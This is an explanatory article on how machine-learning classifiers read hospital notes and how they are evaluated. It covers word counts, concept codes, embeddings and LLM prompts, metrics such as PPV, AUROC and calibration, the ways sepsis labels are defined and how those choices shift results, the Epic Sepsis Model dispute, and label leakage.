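# Reliability of machine-learning classifiers that read hospital notes

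## How a classifier reads hospital notes and how it is scored

Clinicians record much of what they know about a patient in clinical notes, the free text that they type, dictate or paste into the patient's record. These include admission notes, daily progress notes, radiology reports and discharge summaries. The rest of the record is largely structured data, meaning entries in fixed fields, such as laboratory values, vital signs and diagnosis codes. A classifier is a program that assigns a patient or a note to a class, such as "opioid misuse" or "no opioid misuse", usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold.

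Hospitals want to classify notes because structured data are incomplete. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, point out that diagnosis codes exist mainly for billing, that institutions assign them inconsistently, and that they often omit secondary diagnoses. During a stay the codes also lag behind treatment, so the progress notes may be the main source for a diagnosis. Afshar, Adelaine and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support*, describe a Wisconsin hospital where a single screening item covered marijuana and all other recreational drugs, and staff had no formal screening for opioid misuse. A patient's opioid history could easily be recorded only in an intake note. Researchers classify notes too, mostly to find patients for studies. Spasic and Nenadic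 (2020), in *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning*, reviewed 110 studies from a search they ran in August 2018 and found that most used only hundreds or thousands of documents for training, usually from the researchers' own institution.

### What the notes look like

Progress notes are seldom continuous prose. In the hospital notes behind *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, a template created the headings automatically: interval history, problem list, allergies, scheduled medications, physical exam, labs, imaging, assessment and plan, and a dozen others. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, distinguish such templated text from direct text, which the author types or dictates, and from copied text, which the author pastes from elsewhere in the chart. Copied text can go out of date with nothing in its wording to show it. According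 to one pasted line in their sample, a patient's blood oxygen had improved and the team was stopping dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart. By then the oxygen level had fallen again and the team had restarted the drug.

Hospital notes are full of abbreviations that clinicians rarely spell out. "MS" can stand for morphine sulfate or multiple sclerosis, and "RA" for rheumatoid arthritis, right atrium or room air, according to the review *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives* (Kugic, Martin and colleagues, 2024). Many short forms are invented locally, and the same letters may mean different things in different specialties or hospitals.

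Clinicians also record what they did not find. These entries are usually called "pertinent negatives", which *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* defines as findings and diseases that a record describes as absent, such as "Extremities showed no cyanoses." The name of a disease in a note is therefore weak evidence that the patient has it. The disease may be recorded as absent, as only possible, as an episode from years ago or as a relative's condition. According to *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit*, these distinctions drastically change the value of a mention as evidence.

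### One sentence, four representations

A hospital note might say "denies heroin use, mother had OUD" (opioid use disorder). A human reader understands that the patient reports no heroin use and that the mother had the disorder. A program has to work this out from numbers that represent the text, which developers can produce in several ways. Balch, Desaraju and colleagues (2025) applied three of the four methods below to the same set of operation notes in *Language Models for Multilabel Document Classification of Surgical Concepts*.

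The simplest way is to count words. Balch and colleagues converted the text to lower case, dropped punctuation, numbers and common words such as "the", reduced the remaining words to their roots, and counted single words and runs of up to four words. In the single-word counts, the invented sentence becomes a 1 for each of "deny", "heroin", "use", "mother" and "OUD", and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. These counts ignore word order, so "Had heroin use, mother denies OUD" gives the same counts but means the opposite for the patient. Counting runs of words keeps some of the order, since "deny heroin" becomes a feature of its own, but in "denies alcohol, tobacco, cocaine or heroin" the words "denies" and "heroin" are too far apart to fall in the same run of four. A common refinement, tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency), multiplies each count by a weight that grows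 with the rarity of the word across all notes, so that "heroin" matters more than "use", but it doesn't add any information about word order.

Concept extraction replaces words with entries from a medical vocabulary, so different wordings of one idea can share a code. Afshar and colleagues used cTAKES, an open-source program that finds medical terms and maps each to a code in the Unified Medical Language System, a catalogue maintained by the US National Library of Medicine. "Heroin misuse" receives the code C0600241, and "history of heroin misuse" receives C3266350. The invented sentence should produce one code for heroin use and one for opioid use disorder, and if the processing stops there, the patient seems to have both. cTAKES has a module for negation, but Afshar and colleagues left it off in their screening tool.

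ConText, a widely adopted set of rules, uses lists of trigger phrases to detect negation and family history. *ContextD*, a study of Dutch clinical text, explains that each concept starts with default values: not negated, recent, and about the patient. A trigger phrase in the same sentence changes a value, so "no signs of" before "viral infection", or "ruled out" after it, marks the infection as negated. A trigger that comes before a concept applies until the end of the sentence unless a terminating phrase stops it earlier. Suppose a note reads "denies heroin use, mother has OUD" (opioid use disorder), and both "denies" and "mother" are on the lists. ConText correctly marks heroin use as negated and OUD as someone else's, but it also wrongly marks OUD as negated, because a comma does not stop "denies". This mistake would not affect a screener for the patient's own opioid misuse, but a tool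 that looked for family risk would miss the mother's OUD. A single word can also contain a negation, and *Automated Detection of Substance-Use Status and Related Information from Clinical Text* had to add rules for "nondrinker".

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a piece of text. A pre-trained encoder is a neural network that computes embeddings and has already been trained on a large body of unlabeled text. In *BioClinical ModernBERT*, Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) hid 30 percent of the tokens (words or parts of words) in a first training phase and 15 percent in a second, and trained the network to predict them from the text on both sides. If "heroin" were hidden in the invented sentence, good predictions would include "alcohol" and "tobacco". Because the network uses the surrounding text, its embedding of "heroin" after "denies" differs from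 its embedding of "heroin" after "injects". The training text contained 50.7 billion tokens of biomedical articles and 2.8 billion tokens of clinical text from 20 data sets, but more than 95 percent of the clinical text came from MIMIC, a collection of records from one Boston hospital.

A developer then adds a small final layer and trains it, often together with the encoder, on labelled notes. An embedding has no field marked "negated" or "mother", so only testing can show whether it preserves those distinctions. Many encoders accept only 512 tokens at a time, so longer notes must be split, though BioClinical ModernBERT accepts 8,192. If a split falls just after "mother", the next piece begins with "had OUD", and the classifier may attribute the disorder to the patient.

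A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on very large text collections that can follow written instructions. To use one as a classifier, the developer writes a prompt. Balch and colleagues supplied the note, background on the task, a few worked instructions, a question and the format for the response. Mukherjee and colleagues asked about one diagnosis per prompt and requested a final yes or no. For the invented sentence, the prompt might be: "Does this patient misuse opioids? Ignore relatives. Answer yes or no." The instruction to ignore relatives does what ConText needs trigger lists to do, although LLMs differ a good deal in how often they answer correctly. The output is also awkward to score because a yes or no provides no number to compare with a threshold. Some models also ignored the requested format, so Mukherjee and colleagues had a second LLM reduce every response to yes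 or no.

### Training, threshold and held-out test

Word counts, concept codes and embeddings are only inputs. Training turns them into a score with the help of labels, a label being the class recorded for each case. Logistic regression, which Balch and colleagues used on their word counts, computes

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the predicted probability of the condition, each x is a count, and training picks the weights b that bring p closest to the labels. Give the invented sentence some invented weights: −4 for b₀, +2.5 for "heroin", +3 for "OUD", −0.5 for "deny", −0.3 for "mother" and 0 for "use". The sum is 0.7 and p is 0.67, a high score for a patient who reports no heroin use. Better weights would help only so far. In a sum of this kind "deny" always contributes the same amount, whether the patient denies heroin or chest pain.

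The threshold converts p into a decision, and researchers disagree on how to set it. Balch and colleagues tried cutoffs in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the best F1, a summary measure defined below. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that the threshold should be based on the harm of each kind of error rather than chosen by optimising a statistic. A threshold of 0.10 means accepting up to nine false positives for each true positive, and a threshold of 0.05 up to nineteen. Optimising a statistic seems harmless enough for extracting data from old operation notes. At the bedside, Van Calster and colleagues have the better argument, since a missed case and a needless alert rarely do equal harm.

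A classifier with thousands of adjustable weights can fit the quirks of its training notes, so developers test it on notes they held out. Balch and colleagues split their notes into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then repeated the process until every part had been tested. Their reference standard, the method that decides the true class in a test, was annotation by hand. Internal validation tests a model on held-out patients from the same population, while external validation tests the unchanged model on patients from a different institution.

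### The measures on 1,000 admissions

Suppose a hospital runs a classifier on 1,000 admissions. Fifty of the patients have the condition, so the prevalence is 0.05. The classifier flags 80 patients, and 40 of them have the condition.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 910 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the classifier flags, here 40 of 50, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged, here 910 of 950, or 0.96. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 40 of 80, or 0.50. Machine-learning papers call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision". Van Calster and colleagues regard PPV as more clinically relevant than sensitivity and specificity because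 it is calculated among flagged patients, and clinicians can see the flag. The other two are calculated according to whether patients have the condition, which clinicians don't yet know at the bedside. PPV falls as the condition becomes rarer, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, here 2 × 0.50 × 0.80 / (0.50 + 0.80) = 0.62. It ignores the 910 patients whom the classifier correctly did not flag, and would be the same if there were 9,100 of them. Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is (40 + 910) / 1,000 = 0.95. A program that never flags anyone would also have an accuracy of 0.95, because it would be right about 950 of the 1,000 patients, but its sensitivity would be zero. High accuracy can therefore be misleading when a data set has class imbalance, meaning that one class is much rarer than the other.

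All these figures are calculated at a single threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers every threshold. It is the probability that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it. The example contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one patient with the condition and one without, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in the right order. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every pair is in the right order.

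The AUPRC is the area under the curve of PPV against sensitivity, and its chance level equals the prevalence, which is 0.05 here. An AUPRC of 0.40 would be far above chance in this hospital but below chance in one where half the patients had the condition. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that both measures average the false positive rate (1 minus specificity) over the scores of the patients who have the condition. The AUROC uses that rate unchanged. The AUPRC first divides it by the share of all patients whom the classifier would flag at that score, so a false positive near the top of the ranking lowers the AUPRC far more than one lower down. At the example's threshold, the false positive rate is 40/950 and the flagged share is 80/1,000. Dividing the first by the second, multiplying by 0.95 (the share of patients without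 the condition) and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.50, which is the PPV at that threshold.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 0.30, about 30 in 100 should have the condition. Over the whole hospital, the 1,000 predicted risks should add up to about 50, the number of patients with the condition. If they add up to 100, the classifier overstates risk twofold on average. Neither AUROC nor AUPRC can detect this. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of dividing every predicted risk by 100. The ranking of patients stays the same, so both measures do too, but hardly anyone would then reach a sensible threshold.

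None of this shows whether acting on the flags does more good than harm. To assess that, Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure such as net benefit, which is the proportion of true positives minus the proportion of false positives multiplied by t / (1 − t), where t is the risk threshold for flagging. If the example's threshold is a risk of 0.10, net benefit is 0.040 − 0.040 × 1/9, or about 0.036. Flagging nobody scores 0 and flagging everybody scores −0.056, so the classifier does better than both when errors are weighted this way.

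### From score to alert

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice when they are making a decision. *Clinical Decision Support*, a page from ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, lists computer alerts, order sets, documentation templates and patient summaries as forms of it. A classifier's score is most naturally delivered as an alert.

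In the Wisconsin opioid screener, the record system sends clinicians' notes to a cloud server, where a program passes new text to cTAKES every 15 minutes and gets back concept codes. The software pools all notes from a patient's first 24 hours in hospital into one document, turns its codes into embeddings, and feeds these to a neural network that computes a probability of opioid misuse. When a clinician opens the patient's chart, the record system requests this probability, and if it is at least 0.05, an alert recommends a consultation with the addiction medicine service. Afshar and colleagues chose that cutoff by comparing several on validation data, and judged that the consultants could handle the number of alerts it would produce. After interviewing five prospective users, they gave clinicians a way to refuse the recommendation.

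## What the label stands for

The column headed "Condition present" in the example of 1,000 admissions assumed that someone knew which 50 patients had the condition. In a real test, that column holds labels taken from record entries, such as a billing code, an order for a blood culture or a line in a discharge summary. A label may not match the condition itself or the rule for deciding who has it. In sepsis, for example, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A septic patient can fail the rule because nobody measured the right blood value, and a patient who meets the rule can go home without a sepsis code because the discharging doctor wrote only "pneumonia". A classifier learns to reproduce the record entry, but the clinician who sees its alert interprets it as information about the condition.

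Sepsis shows these gaps better than most conditions because no laboratory test confirms it. Its labels have also been studied unusually often, though mostly for classifiers that use structured data and no notes. Developers of note classifiers take their labels from the same sources.

### Where labels come from

| Source of the label | What the entry records | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Billing codes | What the hospital put on the bill | Omits many true cases, especially milder ones; varies by hospital and year |
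| Criteria computed from vital signs and laboratory values | Whether measurements and treatments fit a pattern | Mistakes chronic organ disease for new disease; treats missing tests as normal |
| Questionnaires | What staff asked and the patient answered | Misses what patients deny or nobody asks |
| Chart review | A trained reader's judgement of the record | Readers disagree, and cannot see what nobody wrote down |
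| Clinicians' actions | What clinicians suspected and treated | Omits missed cases; includes precautionary treatment |
| Another model's output | A program's reading of the record | Repeats that program's mistakes consistently |

Billing codes are easy to obtain, and researchers have measured their errors. Mellhammar, Wollter and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review*, checked the records of 997 patients from the Scania region of Sweden. Of the patients with an explicit sepsis code, 84.4 percent had sepsis (the PPV), but the codes identified only 25.3 percent of patients with sepsis (the sensitivity). A German chart review, *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, found a similar pattern and also showed that the codes tend to capture sicker patients. Of the patients coded with severe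 sepsis, 41.9 percent died in hospital, compared with 27.8 percent of those whom reviewers identified from the charts.

Coding also varies by hospital and by year. In *Variation in identifying sepsis and organ dysfunction*, the sensitivity of hospitals' billing data for sepsis ranged from 5 to 54 percent, with a median of 30. Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, applied fixed clinical criteria to hospital records from 2009 to 2014 and found that the incidence of sepsis was flat, while the incidence according to billing codes rose by 10.3 percent a year. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* points to growing awareness of sepsis and to financial incentives for coding patients as sicker. A classifier trained on the codes of 2009 and tested on those of 2014 would be tested on labels assigned differently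 from the ones it learned, even if the illness had not changed.

Labels taken from questionnaires depend on what was asked, as with the Wisconsin hospital's single drug question, and even a specific questionnaire can miss patients who misuse opioids. Labels taken from clinicians' actions can be wrong because of what clinicians overlook or do as a precaution. If an antibiotic order marks a patient as infected, the labels miss infections that nobody noticed and wrongly include patients who got antibiotics only as a precaution.

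The newest kind of label comes from another model. *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs* (2025) describes a program that infers the time of sepsis onset from the narrative of a case report. On nine reports where the comparison made sense, an estimate based on a full organ-failure score matched the clinicians' time exactly in six and was 24 hours off in one. An estimate based on a shorter bedside score was off by about 126 hours on average, apparently because case reports mention the relevant signs late. Nine cases are too few to establish much about accuracy, but a classifier trained on the times from the shorter score would learn how doctors write up cases rather than how the disease progresses.

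### The Sepsis-3 rule, step by step

*The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". Most machine-learning researchers now use this definition. No field in a hospital record contains a dysregulated response, so programs rely on other information in the record.

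1. **Suspected infection.** The program looks for a blood culture and a course of antibiotics close together in time. If the antibiotics came first, the culture must follow within 24 hours. If the culture came first, the antibiotics must follow within 72 hours. The earlier of the two is the time of suspicion.
2. **Organ failure.** The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) gives up to four points to each of six systems: lungs, circulation, liver, blood clotting, kidneys and nervous system. The program looks for a rise of at least two points in a window around the time of suspicion, often from 48 hours before it to 24 hours after.
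3. **Onset.** A patient who passes both steps has sepsis. The definition does not fix the hour at which it began.

For example, a patient enters intensive care at 02:00, and at 04:00 new blood results raise the SOFA score from 0 to 2. A doctor takes a blood culture at 10:00 and starts antibiotics at 14:00. Because the antibiotics came within 72 hours of the culture, the time of suspicion is 10:00, and the organ failure six hours earlier falls inside the window. The patient therefore counts as septic under the rule, whatever the culture result. In the hospitals that Rhee and colleagues studied, only 17.2 percent of patients who met a similar rule had a positive blood culture.

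Turning the Sepsis-3 definition into code requires many choices. One is the window for the SOFA rise, which published studies have started anywhere from 3 to 48 hours before suspicion of infection and ended 3 to 24 hours after. Others include how many doses make a course of antibiotics, whether a urine culture counts, and what to do when nobody ran a test. *Rare Event Early Detection* (2026) reports that the widely used code from AI Clinician, a 2018 machine-learning project, tends to select a larger and less severely ill group, with more false positives. According to the same paper, Sepsis-3 does not fully suit trauma patients.

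*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* inferred suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics because its Berlin intensive-care database had no culture results. *Prognostic discrimination of SOFA-2 vs. SOFA-1* followed three groups of patients, all labelled as having sepsis but each identified differently. One group met the computed Sepsis-3 rule, another had a recorded diagnosis plus a SOFA score of at least 2, and clinicians reviewed the third case by case.

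The score itself has also changed. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) added newer organ-support treatments and new thresholds. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, applied both versions to 74,615 intensive-care patients with suspected infection. The two versions gave the same result for 89.6 percent of them. Another 3.5 percent were septic only under the old score and 6.8 percent only under the new one. A low dose of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, earns three points under the old score and two under the new, a difference that can change whether a patient counts as septic. Between 8 and 9 percent of the patients who were septic under only one version died in intensive care, compared with 6.7 percent of those septic under neither and 15.6 percent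 of those septic under both. Zhu and colleagues advise using both scores until experts agree on new sepsis criteria.

### Three readings of one rule

Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, measured how the missing onset time affects a classifier's results. They took the intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III, a release of the Boston collection, and set the onset in three ways that other researchers had already used: at the rise in SOFA, at the suspicion of infection, or at whichever came first. They then trained an ensemble of decision trees, a neural network and a survival model to predict onset under each definition, using only structured data.

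The database contained between 867 and 2,178 admissions with sepsis, depending on the reading of the rule and the width of the SOFA window. Much of this spread comes from a routine exclusion. Cohen and colleagues dropped patients who became septic within four hours of entering intensive care, since there would be nothing left to predict. The imagined patient who arrived at 02:00 is dropped if onset means organ failure, which came two hours after arrival, but kept if it means suspicion of infection, which came after eight.

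Under the same reading of the label, the best model beat the others by 0.01 to 0.05 in AUROC. Changing the reading moved a single model's AUROC by up to 0.06. The strongest model scored lower under the hardest reading (the earlier of the two times) than the weakest model did under the easiest (the time of suspicion), so a reader comparing those two results from separate papers would pick the weaker model.

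The interpretation that is easiest to predict is not necessarily the best. When Cohen and colleagues removed the same early cases under every interpretation, the differences in performance shrank, so much of the advantage had come from which patients remained in the test. They think the time of organ failure makes the most clinical sense, and its scores were neither the highest nor the lowest. Changing the width of the SOFA window hardly affected performance, although it considerably changed the number of patients.

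### Sepsis-3 against the Adult Sepsis Event

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed the Adult Sepsis Event as a rule for counting cases across hospitals. It defines infection more strictly, requiring a culture and normally at least four days of antibiotics. Organ failure means starting a ventilator or a drug that supports blood pressure, or a large change in a laboratory value, such as a doubling of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear.

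*Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* (Chaganti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applied both rules to 96,992 adults admitted through one hospital's emergency department. Of the 10,175 who met Sepsis-3, only 5,308, or 52.2 percent, also met the Adult Sepsis Event. The rules agreed much better on who did not have sepsis, at 95 percent, as expected when most patients have neither infection nor organ failure.

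Chaganti and colleagues compared the billing codes of the two groups. Patients who met only Sepsis-3 more often had chronic kidney or liver disease, clotting disorders or bleeding. This is because Singer and colleagues set the SOFA score before the infection at zero unless the patient is known to have had organ trouble already. If a patient's creatinine has been high for years, enough for two kidney points, a program without access to that history counts those points as a rise of two. A culture and a short course of antibiotics are then enough for the program to label the patient septic. The CDC's approach compares creatinine with a baseline estimated for the same patient, so a stable high value doesn't count as new organ dysfunction.

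The study then trained a neural network on blood tests, vital signs, age and sex, again without notes. It reached an AUROC of 0.88 with either label, and 0.90 with a consensus of the two. The gain is hard to interpret because the consensus changed the test labels as well as the training labels, and patients on whom two rules agree are probably easier to classify. The researchers had also excluded more than 11,000 patients under each rule as unclear, for example those who did not meet the criteria but had a sepsis code or a positive culture, and a hospital cannot exclude such patients. The consensus model's PPV was 22.9 percent among patients with underlying kidney disease, against 36 percent over the whole test set. Three of the five researchers work for Siemens Healthineers, a medical technology company.

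### The Epic Sepsis Model dispute

A disagreement of this kind became public in 2021. Epic Systems, whose record software ran in 56 percent of US hospitals and health systems, supplied a model that computed a sepsis risk score from structured data. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays there and found an AUROC of 0.63.

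Malcom traces the discrepancy to how Epic developed the model in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the university's own account. Epic counted every case billed as sepsis and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis the clinicians missed were therefore unlikely to be counted as cases. The Michigan group counted patients who met the CDC's surveillance criteria, or who had a sepsis code together with signs of inflammation and organ failure. It also removed scores that the model produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh told Malcom that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis, and he did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis.

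It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the definition, because the hospital, the patients and the rule all changed together. Cohen and colleagues saw shifts of up to 0.06 from three readings of a single rule. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored a later version of Epic's model against three different rules in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. The 2021 gap was larger, at 0.13 to 0.20, so labels probably account for a good part of it but, on this evidence, not all.

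According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low alert threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. Alerts went off for 18 percent of patients and were right about 12 percent of the time. Those figures depend on the threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range, but the AUROC does not, because it covers every threshold. Epic also pointed out that the model would likely have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The Michigan group had reported the same 183 patients, who made up 7 percent of all patients with sepsis. "Missed" here meant that the patient had not received timely antibiotics, so this label was also based on what clinicians did.

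### Labelling "possible pneumonia"

The same phrase in a note can get different labels depending on what the label stands for. Suppose an admission note reads "possible pneumonia, start ceftriaxone" (an antibiotic), and a note two days later reads "chest film clear, breathlessness due to heart failure, stop antibiotics". An annotator who labels the first note by its wording would mark pneumonia as uncertain, one who labels by treatment would mark it as present, and one who labels by what the patient turned out to have would mark it as absent. All three choices are defensible, but a data set that mixes them has no consistent meaning. If the classifier can only answer yes or no, the project also needs a written rule on whether "possible" counts as yes or no.

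Rhee and colleagues had to write such a decision for infection. Their physicians read the full records of 510 hospital stays without knowing the billing codes or whether the computed criteria had flagged the patient. "Definite infection" required a positive culture or imaging and a matching clinical picture. "Possible infection" required documentation that the medical team presumed an infection, treated it and found no other cause. The physicians labeled a stay as sepsis if the patient had either kind of infection and it had raised the SOFA score by two points. Under these rules, the patient with heart failure has no infection. If the team had finished the antibiotics and found no other explanation, the same admission note would belong to a positive case.

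The label can depend on events after the note was written. When it does, a classifier that sees only the admission note will get some patients wrong, and so would any doctor reading it at the time. The opposite problem arises when reviewers take their label from the same text that the classifier reads.

Other reviewers use different criteria. Mellhammar and colleagues state that infection has no reference standard, and they used criteria that two of them had helped to develop. Trained researchers classified each patient first, an infectious diseases physician checked the classification, and a second physician decided when the two differed. This procedure gives each patient one label, even though some cases remain hard to classify.

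### Agreement between annotators

Annotation projects usually have two people label the same notes independently and then report how far they agree. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this (the name belongs to an earlier Cohen, not to the sepsis study):

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

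Say two annotators each read 100 notes for pneumonia.

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| First annotator: no | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If two raters agree on 85 of 100 notes, their observed agreement is 0.85. Suppose the first says yes to 25 percent of the notes and the second to 20 percent. By chance, they would both say yes to 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 of the notes and both say no to 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, so their expected agreement is 0.65. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

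Kappa can also measure agreement between two fixed formulas, and the result depends on the patients. *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score* classified 516 patients and found 269 septic under the old SOFA score and 249 under the new one, all of them among the 269. The two scores therefore agreed on 496 of the 516 patients. Chance agreement is almost exactly one half, so kappa is 0.92. The percentages that Zhu and colleagues report for the same two scores give a kappa of only about 0.79, and in their much larger group the new score found more septic patients than the old one.

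For the same raw agreement, kappa is lower when a condition is rare. If one annotator marks 4 notes in 100, the other marks 3, and they share only one, they agree on 95 notes, but kappa is 0.26. The low kappa is informative because they disagree on five of the six notes that at least one of them marked.

High agreement does not show that a label is correct, because two annotators can follow the same guideline to the same wrong answer or trust the same outdated line pasted into a note. Agreement among billing rules has the same limit. *A comparative analysis of sepsis digital phenotyping methods* (2021) applied several definitions based on billing codes to more than 22,000 intensive-care patients. Most agreed with one another on who had sepsis but disagreed considerably with Sepsis-3.

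### Marking against a flawed reference standard

When a classifier and its reference standard disagree, the test counts the classifier as wrong. This limits the accuracy a test can show, and the chart reviews by Rhee and colleagues allow a rough calculation of that limit. Measured against those reviews, the team's computed criteria had a sensitivity of 69.7 percent and a PPV of 70.4 percent.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 admissions, 60 patients have sepsis, about the rate that Rhee and colleagues found. The computed criteria label 60 patients as septic, but only 42 of these are, and 18 septic patients go unlabelled. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 60 septic patients, but when tested against those labels, only 42 of its flags would count as correct. The 18 septic patients without a label would count as false alarms, and the 18 wrongly labelled patients would count as misses. The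 perfect detector would appear to have a PPV and sensitivity of 0.70 and an AUROC of 0.84.

A classifier that copied the criteria, including their mistakes, would score 1.0 on all three measures. Any classifier that beats the perfect detector on this test does so by reproducing some of those mistakes. A high score against a computed label can therefore come from detecting the condition or from reproducing the label's errors, and testing on more data labeled the same way cannot distinguish the two.

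A common shortcut for improving the labels on test cases is to have an expert re-examine only the cases where the classifier and the label disagree. This helps, but it favours the classifier, because corrections can only raise its score and nobody looks at the cases where both are wrong. Having the reviewer also check a random sample of cases, without seeing the classifier's output, avoids this bias.

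### When label errors average out

Developers who train on codes or computed criteria have a reasonable defence. A model fits thousands of cases at once, and if the errors fall at random they tend to cancel. Let p(x) be the true probability that a patient with record x has the condition. Let a be the chance that a patient without it gets a positive label, and b the chance that a patient with it gets a negative one. Then the probability of a positive label is

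a + (1 − a − b) × p(x)

As long as a and b are the same for everyone and add up to less than 1, this quantity rises whenever p(x) rises. A model that learns it perfectly ranks patients in the correct order, even though many of its labels were wrong. If billing codes missed 68 percent of septic patients entirely at random and never marked a patient without sepsis as septic, a model could still learn the right ranking from them. Its predicted risks would be too low, with a true risk of 0.30 appearing as about 0.10, so it would need recalibration before anyone chose a threshold. A classifier can therefore become more accurate than the labels it learned from, but showing this requires a better reference standard.

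The defence fails when the errors depend on the patient, and the sepsis evidence suggests that they usually do. Coders miss milder cases more often than severe ones, so a model trained on codes learns severity along with sepsis. The Sepsis-3 criteria are wrong more often for people with chronic kidney disease, and a model trained on them will flag these patients too readily. More training data only makes the model reproduce these errors more closely. Pooling data from several hospitals adds another pattern. If one hospital codes sepsis in 5 percent of its septic patients and another in 54 percent, a note's local abbreviations or template headings help predict the label, although they have nothing to do with the patient.

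The size of the training set also matters, because random errors weaken the signal by the factor 1 − a − b, and a model needs more cases to find a weaker signal. In training sets as small as most of those that Spasic and Nenadic reviewed, a few dozen wrong labels on the positive cases can seriously harm the model.

Random label errors do not average out in the test set. They pull the AUROC towards 0.5, and a larger test set only estimates the wrong figure more precisely. Limited chart review is therefore more useful for test cases than for training cases. Rhee and colleagues reviewed 510 hospital stays by hand to evaluate criteria that they applied to millions, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the criteria's sensitivity still ran from 52.9 to 92.0 percent.

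## When the notes already contain the answer

Leakage is information in the input that reveals the label but would be missing or meaningless when clinicians use the tool. A classifier that relies on it does well in testing but badly on the ward, where nobody has written the revealing words yet. According to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, leakage is the machine-learning counterpart of accidental unblinding in a clinical trial. Even a patient number can reveal the label if a developer collects positive cases from one source and negative cases from another, then numbers the patients source by source.

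Strong evidence in the notes is not always leakage. "Known heroin use" in an admission note is strong evidence of opioid misuse, but a clinician wrote it before the screening tool ran, and the tool's job is to find such lines. "Started sepsis bundle" is leakage if the tool is meant to give early warning. A bundle is the set of tests and treatments that staff start when they suspect sepsis, so by the time the phrase appears, they already suspect what the alert was supposed to flag.

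Whether a line in a note counts as leakage can depend on when the tool makes its prediction. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) used language models to predict death from cancer patients' discharge summaries. Of 121 lung cancer patients discharged to hospice, 103 died within 90 days. The main analysis included these patients because the summary already names the destination when the prediction is made, and a second analysis excluded them as a check. In a tool that predicts death on the day of admission, the word "hospice" from the same summary would be leakage, because the summary is not written until discharge.

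### Text and codes from after the event

Hospitals complete much of a patient's record late in the stay or after it. Doctors write the discharge summary at the end, and coders finalize the diagnosis codes after the patient leaves. Yet models meant to make predictions during the stay often use both as inputs.

In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could predict death in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same admission. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a newer release of the Boston collection. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, better than published models that used far more of the record. Cardiac arrest, brain death and an encounter for palliative care were among the codes with the largest weights. One model also used a code for a superficial injury to the cornea, perhaps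 because clinicians record small complaints when a patient is otherwise stable. Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 used that admission's codes as inputs, despite a warning in the database's documentation.

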